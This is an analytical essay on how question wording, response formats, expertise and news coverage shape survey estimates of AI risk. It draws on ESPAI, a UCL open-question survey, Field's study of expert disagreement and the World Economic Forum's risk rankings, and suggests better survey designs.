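In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) studied how people's probability estimates change when a question names the parts of an event, which is called unpacking. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes", judged separately, were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

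In their theory, people judge an event by the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, called its support. If *s*(A) is the support for an event and *s*(B) the support for the alternative, then

judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

and unpacking A into parts can increase *s*(A), because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose a catastrophe has a support of 1 in someone's mind and no catastrophe has 19. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. If the question instead names war, misuse and loss of control, and each has a support of 0.6, the total is 1.8 and the probability rises to 1.8/20.8, or about 9%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of good and neutral outcomes raises the support for no catastrophe from 19 to 30, the probability falls to about 3%.

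Both effects may be present in ESPAI. Unpacking could explain why respondents gave a catastrophe from loss of control a higher probability than one from AI advances in general. Perhaps the phrase about control reminded people of a way for things to go wrong that "AI advances" did not bring to mind. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The means differed by about 3 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 2 points if both sets of answers were equally spread out. In the 2022 survey, the medians were also 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, according to AI Impacts.

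The question about the long-run impact of HLMI splits the alternative to "extremely bad" into four better outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the three direct questions, which most of the same people answered later in the survey. If anything, the five-outcome question should have produced the higher figure, because respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction or disempowerment. Listing the better outcomes plausibly lowered the mean, though the order of the questions may also have contributed.

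### Imagining the outcome

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Carroll attributed this to availability, since an outcome people have just imagined comes to mind easily.

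A respondent who reads "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction?" has to think about extinction but not about a future without it. We can't assume that this raises the estimate as much as it did for the election, because an extinction with no stated cause is harder to picture than a Carter victory. A respondent who tries to picture it and fails may conclude that it is unlikely.

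### When will machines outperform people?

The strongest evidence that wording affects AI researchers' answers comes from ESPAI's questions about timing. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability of HLMI within each.

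Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away for people given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away for people given periods and asked for probabilities. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. The two formats should give the same result, because the answers to both are points on the same curve.

The published forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, combines the two groups. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have announced either 2040 or 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still evidence that opinion changed, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years and even the later 2023 result was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast.

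An even larger gap appears when the question is about jobs instead of tasks. AI Impacts asked some respondents when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than workers.

| Question in 2023 | Years until human-level performance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents give years | 17 |
| All tasks, respondents give probabilities | 34 |
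| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |
| Respondent's own area of AI, projected from past progress | 19 |

The first four rows give the time until a 50% chance. For the last row, AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. If a respondent had worked in an area for 10 years and thought it had covered a third of the distance, the area would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years.

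An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations were nevertheless about 70 years apart, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents also forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

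Those preliminary questions may have had the same effect as unpacking. Someone who has just thought about surgery, and then about the hardest job to automate, has several obstacles in mind. A person asked about "every task" may think of a typical task. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the respondents about all occupations without the preliminary questions.

Some changes of wording make no difference. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, everyone saw four examples of such research, and half the respondents in 2023 also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The extra example did not affect the results, perhaps because respondents already had an opinion about research priorities or because the example was too similar to the others to matter.

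### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in a survey of the public. College graduates were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, or 1 in 50. A follow-up survey of people from the same sample first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller.

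The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. A person who considers extinction very unlikely but has no number in mind could write 2% on a scale from 0 to 100. After seeing the odds for lightning and for a newborn becoming president, the same person could think of "very unlikely" as one in several million.

Each format also has its own problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, for probabilities below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. It also warns that readers may judge "1 in X" statements by the size of X and so think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. This advice concerns people who read probabilities, but people who estimate them could make the same mistakes.

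If AI researchers were equally sensitive, ESPAI's median of 5% would tell us very little. Katja Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ to doubt that they are. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny probabilities. She adds that she knows of only one case in which the effect has been seen, and that even if it is common, the answers given after the examples might not be more reliable.

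Her point about rounding is a convincing argument against the idea that respondents have a precise, tiny number in mind and fail to enter it. It is weaker if they have only a vague sense that the event is unlikely and choose a number that looks unlikely in the response format. On a scale from 0 to 100, that number could easily be 5%.

People who had thought most about AI's impacts gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those others gave. Grace also argues that they should have given much lower ones if thinking about improbable events lowered estimates so drastically. This is some evidence that the effect is smaller among researchers, although they may have thought more about AI's impacts because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might protect their respondents, but concede that a similar effect might apply to these respondents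 too. A few hundred respondents would be enough to detect whether the example odds changed researchers' median from 5% to even 1 in 1,000.

### Ticking a risk or naming one

Giving respondents a list of risks also affects what they report. AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The scenarios included false information, AI-assisted weapons, unfair bias and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. For every scenario, more than 30% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Respondents could add their own scenario, but only 115 (9%) did.

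The list may still have been far from complete. The people who saw the shortened diagram of car troubles didn't notice much missing, even though it left out causes that others blamed for more than a third of failures. Adding a scenario also takes more effort than rating one, so respondents may not have added every scenario they thought of.

An open question, which people answer in their own words, shows which risks come to mind without prompting. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asked members of the public to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents to an open question can't pick a risk they only learned of from a list of options.

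*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which researchers at University College London (UCL) put an open question to AI researchers. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in AI-related categories of a preprint repository and e-mailed a random selection of 99,516. They offered no payment and sent two reminders. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the published analysis uses 4,260 of them.

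O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts cites 4% for the same survey, which matches the number of people in the final analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs may be over-represented.

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team tried topic-modelling software without success, then sorted the answers by hand. One researcher grouped a tenth of them, and the team discussed and revised the categories before coding the whole set, giving each answer up to three codes.

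The most common worry, malicious use, was cited by only 10.6% of respondents, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) cited existential risk, defined as fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm".

The 3% figure depends on where the team drew the lines between categories. Four other codes covered related worries: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). ESPAI's extinction questions explicitly included disempowerment, which the UCL team counted separately. Some answers had several codes, so the percentages can't be added, but the share of people with at least one of the five codes must lie between 4% and 12%. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective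 judgement shaped the categories. She also notes that a larger group than the 3% worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

The same respondents also chose harms from a list taken from a survey of the British public. Their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open answers, misinformation was also near the top, but privacy got only 4.0%, training data 1.1%, security 1.2% and fraud 0.9%. Some difference is expected, because people could tick several harms but name only one greatest worry. Still, many researchers evidently consider data misuse and cybercrime real problems without naming either as their main worry.

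### Why 3% and 5% don't contradict each other

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. This figure is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so it measures something different from ESPAI's median of 5%, which is the probability given by the middle respondent.

Imagine 100 researchers who all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They also think AI will almost certainly flood the internet with false information. If 97 of them worry more about false information and 3 worry more about extinction, the UCL question gives 3% and the ESPAI question gives 5%, even though all 100 agree on the chance of extinction.

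Conversely, researchers who put the probability of extinction at 0.1% could all name it as their greatest worry because it would be so much worse than anything else. The UCL result would then be 100%, and ESPAI's median would be 0.1%.

The two surveys roughly agree where they cover similar ground. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by the share of "extreme" concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. So ESPAI's respondents also considered several everyday harms more worrying than an AI catastrophe, though half of them gave extinction or a similar outcome a probability of at least 5%.

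The UCL survey refutes any claim based on ESPAI that extinction is what AI researchers worry about most. But it can't show that they consider extinction negligible, because nobody asked them how likely they thought it was.

### Do extinction questions plant the idea?

Dietterich argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for probabilities hides their diversity and uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

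The second complaint is partly unfair, since ESPAI's published results show how widely the answers vary, and half the respondents rated the eleven scenarios. But the compulsory question about HLMI had to be answered in percentages, so anyone who thought no meaningful number exists had to make one up or leave the survey.

Dietterich's charge is more serious if it means that the questions changed respondents' answers. A question about the probability of extinction suggests that the organisers consider it a real possibility, and someone who has never thought about it may hesitate to write 0%.

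One of AI Impacts' replies concerns the order of the questions. About half the respondents rated eleven harmful scenarios, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, before anything in the survey mentioned extinction, and the three direct questions about extinction came at the end. This counts against the idea that the whole questionnaire was about extinction. However, everyone had seen "human extinction" as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome before reaching the direct questions. Rating eleven harms first might also make people more worried in general.

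The existing data could be used to test whether question order affected the answers. About 1,350 people rated the scenarios before the HLMI question and a similar number did not. If the assignment was random, comparing the two groups' answers to that question would show the effect of thinking about other harms first. The estimated effect on the share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

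The second reply is that four differently worded questions produced similar medians. This is good evidence that the median doesn't depend on a particular phrase, or on whether the question has a time limit. But all four versions mentioned extinction and asked for a percentage. If either feature raises the answers, it would raise all four medians, and they would still be similar. The means also differed more than the medians did.

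Tim van Erven would have liked a question that named a mechanism. Such a question might be clearer, but it would not necessarily get lower answers. ESPAI's question about losing control of AI systems named a mechanism, and its answers had the highest mean and median of the four questions.

A survey about extinction has to mention it at some point, but the organiser can choose when and measure how much the timing affects the answers.

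### Reducing the effect of the wording

The simplest remedy is to begin with an open question, such as "What effects of AI worry you most, if any?", on a page that respondents can't return to. Questions that list risks or ask for probabilities can follow. The organisers could then compare the risks each person volunteers with how likely that person considers a risk once someone names it. Reading thousands of answers takes a long time (Karanam spent a summer on it), but the organisers could code a random sample of a few hundred. A second person should code some of the same answers independently, so that readers can see how much the categories depend on the coder.

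For the probability questions, organisers should vary the wording at random, as AI Impacts does, and concentrate on the changes most likely to matter. To investigate the example odds, they could divide respondents into four groups:

| | Without example odds | With example odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer as a percentage** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 shows the effect of the format alone, and comparing groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of the examples. The choice of examples matters too, so another version could use more common events, such as rolling a six. If the results differ a lot, the organisers should publish each result instead of only an average. For example, the average of 5% and 1 in 30 million is about 2.5%, which matches neither group's answer.

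Random assignment measures the effect of wording but doesn't show which version is right. Showing respondents their answer in several formats may help, an approach that *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends for presenting statistics. After someone enters "5%", an online form could display "5 in 100, or 1 in 20" and ask whether that is what they meant. Someone who had typed 5% to mean "almost impossible" could then correct it.

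In think-aloud tests, AI Impacts asked test respondents to take the survey while explaining what they thought the questions meant and how they arrived at their answers. An organiser could use such tests to learn whether people who read "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" picture humans as dead or as powerless, which Grace says is still unclear. But a handful of interviews won't show how a different format would have changed the numbers, since each person normally sees only one version.

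In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer. These answers are inconsistent, because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question and thought the three probabilities had to add up to 100%. AI Impacts had to discard these answers afterwards, but an online form could flag them immediately and let respondents fix them.

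A questionnaire should include an option such as "I can't give a meaningful estimate". In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers chose "don't know" when asked what data AI companies should be allowed to use for training. The share might be much higher for a question about human extinction, but we can't tell from ESPAI's figures, because a respondent with no idea and one with a carefully considered estimate can enter the same number.

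Some people will choose the "no estimate" option to save effort. It could also bias the remaining answers if sceptics use it more often than worried researchers do. Organisers can reduce these problems by asking those who choose it for a rough range, such as "below 1%" or "above 10%", and by publishing the number who still decline. A result like "30% gave no estimate, and the median of the rest was 5%" would be harder to fit into a headline, but it would show how many researchers had an estimate to give.

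## Telling whether expertise or media attention shaped the answers

Experts who put a number on a risk may be drawing on years of work in their field or on an article they read that morning. The difference matters because people cite expert surveys on the assumption that the answers reflect expert knowledge. The two influences are hard to separate because a researcher's specialism, employer, friends and reading habits tend to go together.

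### Scientists who know different things

For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

Physicists and life scientists could both claim relevant expertise, since a physicist may know how long a container will hold radioactive material and a biologist may know how a leak would affect living tissue. But the life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, and that general outlook probably explains some of the gap.

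Employers mattered too, whatever the scientist's field. Scientists at universities or in state and local government rated the nuclear risks higher than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. Training can't explain such a disagreement between two chemists who were trained the same way.

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 members of the public. The toxicologists paid much more attention to dose, while many of the public thought of a chemical as either safe or dangerous. Knowledge is the obvious explanation, because toxicologists learn early that dose matters. But the toxicologists also disagreed among themselves about how well animal studies predict effects on people, and those in industry tended to see chemicals as less risky than those in universities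 and government did.

Working for a chemical company might make toxicologists less worried about chemicals, through loyalty or daily experience of handling them safely. Or toxicologists who are already less worried may be more willing to take the job, just as religious believers are more likely to go into the philosophy of religion.

Specialists sometimes worry more than the public about some risks. Scheufele and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists Worry About Some Risks More Than the Public*, compared 363 American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 American adults. The researchers were more optimistic about the benefits, but more of them were concerned about new kinds of pollution (20%, compared with 15% of the public) and human health (more than 30%, compared with about 20%). The public worried more about lost privacy and lost jobs.

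We would expect this pattern if knowledge shaped the answers. People who make tiny particles for a living know how little anyone has established about what the particles do in the lungs, but they have no special knowledge of what employers or governments will do with the technology.

Rowe and Wright (2001) were much more sceptical of such comparisons. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, they reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from other people, or more accurately. One of the best-known early comparisons relied on 15 experts, including a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, who rated 30 hazards ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. The lawyer probably had no special expertise in most of these hazards. In later studies, the experts also differed from the public in characteristics such as age and sex, which are related to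 how people judge risk.

The same problem affects research on AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 machine-learning authors and 400 registered US voters about 18 possible harms. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. However, at least 99 of the 120 experts were men, and women usually give higher risk ratings than men do, so gender might explain part of the gap. The 120 experts were also only 1.5% of the 8,000 authors invited, even though each was offered $50 for ten minutes' work.

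Gruetzemacher and colleagues decline to say which group is closer to the truth. Experts may play down risks they are helping to create, or voters may be reacting to emotive subjects such as terrorism. The two groups still agreed on a good deal. Both considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened.

### Familiarity with AI safety

Comparing experts with each other avoids some of these problems. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI. Most of the 1,090 people he contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference, but he also wrote to PhD students, professional contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

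Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" it. But in the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the share who had at least heard of it must be higher than 21%.

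Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers to different statements tended to correlate. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

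The beliefs he describes as two clusters can be correlated without dividing people into two camps. Tall people tend to have large feet, for example, yet most people are somewhere in the middle on both. In this survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with a statement from each cluster.

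The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of those who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

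Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Many AI researchers think almost the opposite. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 ESPAI respondents in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's results give this view a little support, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning ideas. Whether concern rises or falls with expertise therefore depends on which kind of expertise a survey tests.

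### Three ways to explain the same correlation

The first possibility is that knowledge raises concern. A researcher reads the arguments for instrumental convergence, finds them convincing and becomes worried.

Alternatively, concern may lead people to learn about AI safety. Someone already uneasy about AI has more reason to read about scalable oversight than someone who thinks the subject is silly. The same uncertainty about cause and effect makes ESPAI's results on prior thought hard to interpret.

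A third explanation is that belonging to a community leads people both to learn its vocabulary and to worry. People who work at a safety organisation hear its terms every day and spend their time with worried colleagues, so they could learn the terms and become worried without either causing the other.

Field's questions make it hard to rule out the community explanation, because they test whether people know the names of ideas. A researcher could come up with the idea of instrumental convergence independently and still tick "never heard of it". Some probably did, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

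If community fully explained the answers, knowledge and concern should be unrelated among people outside it. The published figures allow a rough test. All nine of the safety researchers' average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so they appear to come from just seven people. Their average agreement that we can always turn an AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, too low for any of the seven to have agreed. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and 15% of them, or about four people, thought we can always turn an AI off.

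Suppose that all seven safety researchers were among the 26 more familiar respondents. Without them, four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21%, compared with 41% of the less familiar respondents. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 20. Most of the gap remains, which is some evidence against the community explanation, but with so few people the margin of error on the smaller gap is about 21 points. People can also share the community's outlook while holding an ordinary academic job.

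Safety researchers also agreed much more than academics did that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 compared with 2.40), and much less that AGI is too far away to worry about (1.86 compared with 3.18). Expecting rapid progress could make someone both more worried and more interested in safety research, and they would then learn the right terms as a by-product.

### News coverage and availability

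News coverage might affect experts through availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely because examples of it come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) demonstrated this in *Availability* by playing people recorded lists of names. One list contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and another contained famous men and less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In a separate test, listeners recalled more of the famous names than the less famous ones.

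In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how often Americans died from each of 41 causes. Respondents overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes and stroke. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many.

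In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the reports of deaths in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease. The causes that the newspapers covered most were generally the ones whose death tolls people overestimated.

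This fits the idea that news coverage distorts people's judgement, but it doesn't prove it. Editors may print stories about tornadoes because readers already find tornadoes frightening. Personal experience also matters. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) found that the cases people remembered among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgements well.

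Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so the examples that come to mind when experts judge such a risk must come from sources such as news stories, novels, films or technical arguments. This could make experts more dependent on media coverage than they would be for a familiar danger. But AI researchers see the technology every day, so they have more evidence to draw on than a newspaper reader does.

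### What was in the news before ESPAI 2023

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched and a few months after two widely publicised letters about AI safety. One letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This timing made the survey a good opportunity to detect any effect of headlines on experts' answers.

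False information, the top concern among the eleven scenarios, had certainly received a lot of coverage. These are the five scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
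| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The public had similar worries about false information. Grace and colleagues cite two American polls from 2023 in which about 80% and 85% of respondents were concerned about it. Perhaps researchers and the public had been reading the same articles, but they had also seen the same deepfakes. False information was already spreading by the time of the survey, whereas some of the other scenarios were years away or might never happen, so it is not surprising that experts ranked it highly.

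The ranking also fits the headlines less well than it first appears. One of the letters was entirely about extinction, yet an AI catastrophe ranked below several everyday harms. The other letter did mention propaganda, so we can find a match if we look for one. Since "concern" can mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be terrible, or both, we can't tell which judgement the news would have changed.

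A ranking from before ChatGPT would help, but the organisers introduced their questions about diverse risks in 2023. The questions they repeated are more informative:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

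Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT or the letters appeared. It rose by only 2 more points during the year when the news covered AI risk heavily. The mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell that year, and the large change was in the forecast for HLMI.

So if the events of 2023 affected researchers, they mostly seem to have changed how soon researchers expected powerful AI, which is a sensible response to seeing what ChatGPT could do. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered each survey and more of them finished it in 2023. Media attention might also have kept the estimates of "extremely bad" outcomes from falling further. Still, these results show little sign that media attention made researchers much more alarmed about extinction.

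### The Global Risks Perception Survey

The World Economic Forum's annual Global Risks Perception Survey is much broader. It asks around a thousand people from business, government, universities and civil society to rate the severity of more than 30 risks, and the Forum publishes the results in the *Global Risks Report* the following January.

| Report | Highest-ranked risk over two years | Misinformation and disinformation over two years | Adverse outcomes of AI over two years | Adverse outcomes of AI over ten years |
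|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cost-of-living crisis | Outside the top ten | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
| 2024 | Misinformation and disinformation | 1st | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | Misinformation and disinformation | 1st | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | Geoeconomic confrontation | 2nd | 30th | 5th |

Anyone who followed the news could probably have guessed most of the top-ranked risks. Respondents ranked the cost of living first in autumn 2022, when inflation was high in much of the world. A year later, when generative AI was widespread and many national elections were approaching, they ranked misinformation first. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes tariffs and sanctions, rose eight places to first in the survey of August and September 2025, after months of disputes over American tariffs.

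The headlines were about real events, so answers that matched them don't show that the experts were repeating the news. New tariffs produce news stories and also make a trade war more likely, so a well-informed expert who never read a newspaper should still have raised their estimate of that risk. Infectious diseases rose from tenth by impact in the 2020 report, prepared before COVID-19, to first in the 2021 report. By then the pandemic was both the biggest news story in the world and a disaster that was killing millions of people.

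The danger of a pandemic existed before COVID, and specialists had warned about it for years. If respondents had judged the risk well in 2019, they would have had less to learn from the event. A large jump in estimated risk after a disaster may therefore mean that the earlier estimate was too low, rather than that the later one is too high.

AI's position in the table is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of media influence. It received enormous media attention between 2023 and 2025 but stayed near the bottom of the two-year ranking. Respondents placed it near the top only when they looked ten years ahead. However, much of the coverage was admiring, so it might have brought benefits to mind more easily than dangers.

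Changes in rank are also an imprecise measure. The Forum revises its list of risks, the respondents change from year to year, and a risk can fall in the ranking because others have become more worrying.

Experts may depend on the news most when they judge risks outside their own specialism. Saeri and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their panel's top concerns differed from the specialists' severity ratings. When all panellists could name their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. But specialists also rated these near the top for severity. Organisers could test this explanation by asking everyone to rate every risk and comparing the specialists in each risk with the other respondents. If media attention matters most outside people's own fields, the non-specialists' ratings should follow the volume of news coverage more closely than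 the specialists' do.

### Experts who are in the news themselves

Journalists also decide which experts the public hears from, and this can give a misleading picture of expert opinion even if media coverage doesn't influence any expert's views.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known evidence on whether experts who attract media attention deserve it. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts the media sought out most tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock's explanation is that people who interpret everything through one big idea make bold, simple predictions, which suit television but are often wrong.

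The best-known voices in AI disagree widely about its risk. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. ESPAI's median of 5% is much less quotable. If journalists prefer confident people, we would expect them to find experts at both extremes and neglect the many in the middle.

One advantage of a survey is that a famous researcher's answer counts no more than anyone else's. ESPAI also offers weak evidence on whether prominent researchers answer differently. Grace and colleagues found that 56% of authors with more than 10,000 citations gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI at least a 5% chance, close to the share among all respondents. But citations measure standing among colleagues, and a much-cited author may never have given an interview. Asking respondents how often journalists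 had contacted them in the past year would be a better test.

We can't use Tetlock's finding about famous experts to decide whom to believe about AI. His experts mostly forecast political and economic events, and he could check those forecasts within years. And when two famous people contradict each other, a general distrust of famous people is an equal reason to doubt both.

### Asking the same people repeatedly

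A single survey can show that knowledge and concern go together, but researchers need to follow the same people over time to see which came first. Each ESPAI wave invites authors afresh, so a change between waves may mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, can track changes in individuals' views because it questions the same members repeatedly.

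Suppose a panel includes 200 researchers who are neither worried about AI nor familiar with the safety literature. Over the next year, 50 of them read some of it, and 15 of those 50 become worried (30%). Of the 150 who read none of it, 15 also become worried (10%). This would be some evidence that reading raises concern. The organisers should also check whether people who were worried at the start were more likely to start reading the literature, since both effects could be present.

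A panel can't rule out every other cause. A new office-mate from a safety organisation might lead a researcher to start reading about the risks and to start worrying about them, even if the reading didn't cause the worry. Taking the survey may also change what members know, since someone asked every year to rate their knowledge of instrumental convergence may look it up.

### Surveying around the news

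Answers from just before and just after a news story help researchers study media attention, and surveys sometimes collect both by chance. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its members to forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, the organisation that runs the benchmark added a result for a new Anthropic model. Only people who replied after that could have seen the new result.

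Comparing people who replied before and after the new result would show how their answers differed, but late respondents may differ from early ones anyway. The result arrived near the end of the survey, so few people may have replied after it. It was also direct evidence about what AI can do, and experts ought to change their forecasts in response. A better test of media influence would use a burst of coverage with little new information, such as coverage of a celebrity's warning or a popular film.

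An organiser can prepare for unexpected news stories by sending invitations at random times. ESPAI invited most of its 18,459 reachable authors on the same day. If it had divided them at random into 52 weekly batches, each batch would have had about 355 people and produced about 53 replies at the same response rate. Comparing the eight weeks before a story with the eight weeks after would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on a change in the share of worried respondents, which is small enough to detect a large effect.

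Tracking the response rate in each batch would also help, because worried people might be more willing to take a survey about AI the week after an alarming story. The result would then rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

If experts' concern rises with media coverage and fades when coverage drops, while the evidence about the risk stays the same, the availability heuristic is a good explanation. A rise that lasts for a year seems more likely to reflect something they learned.

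### Changing what people read

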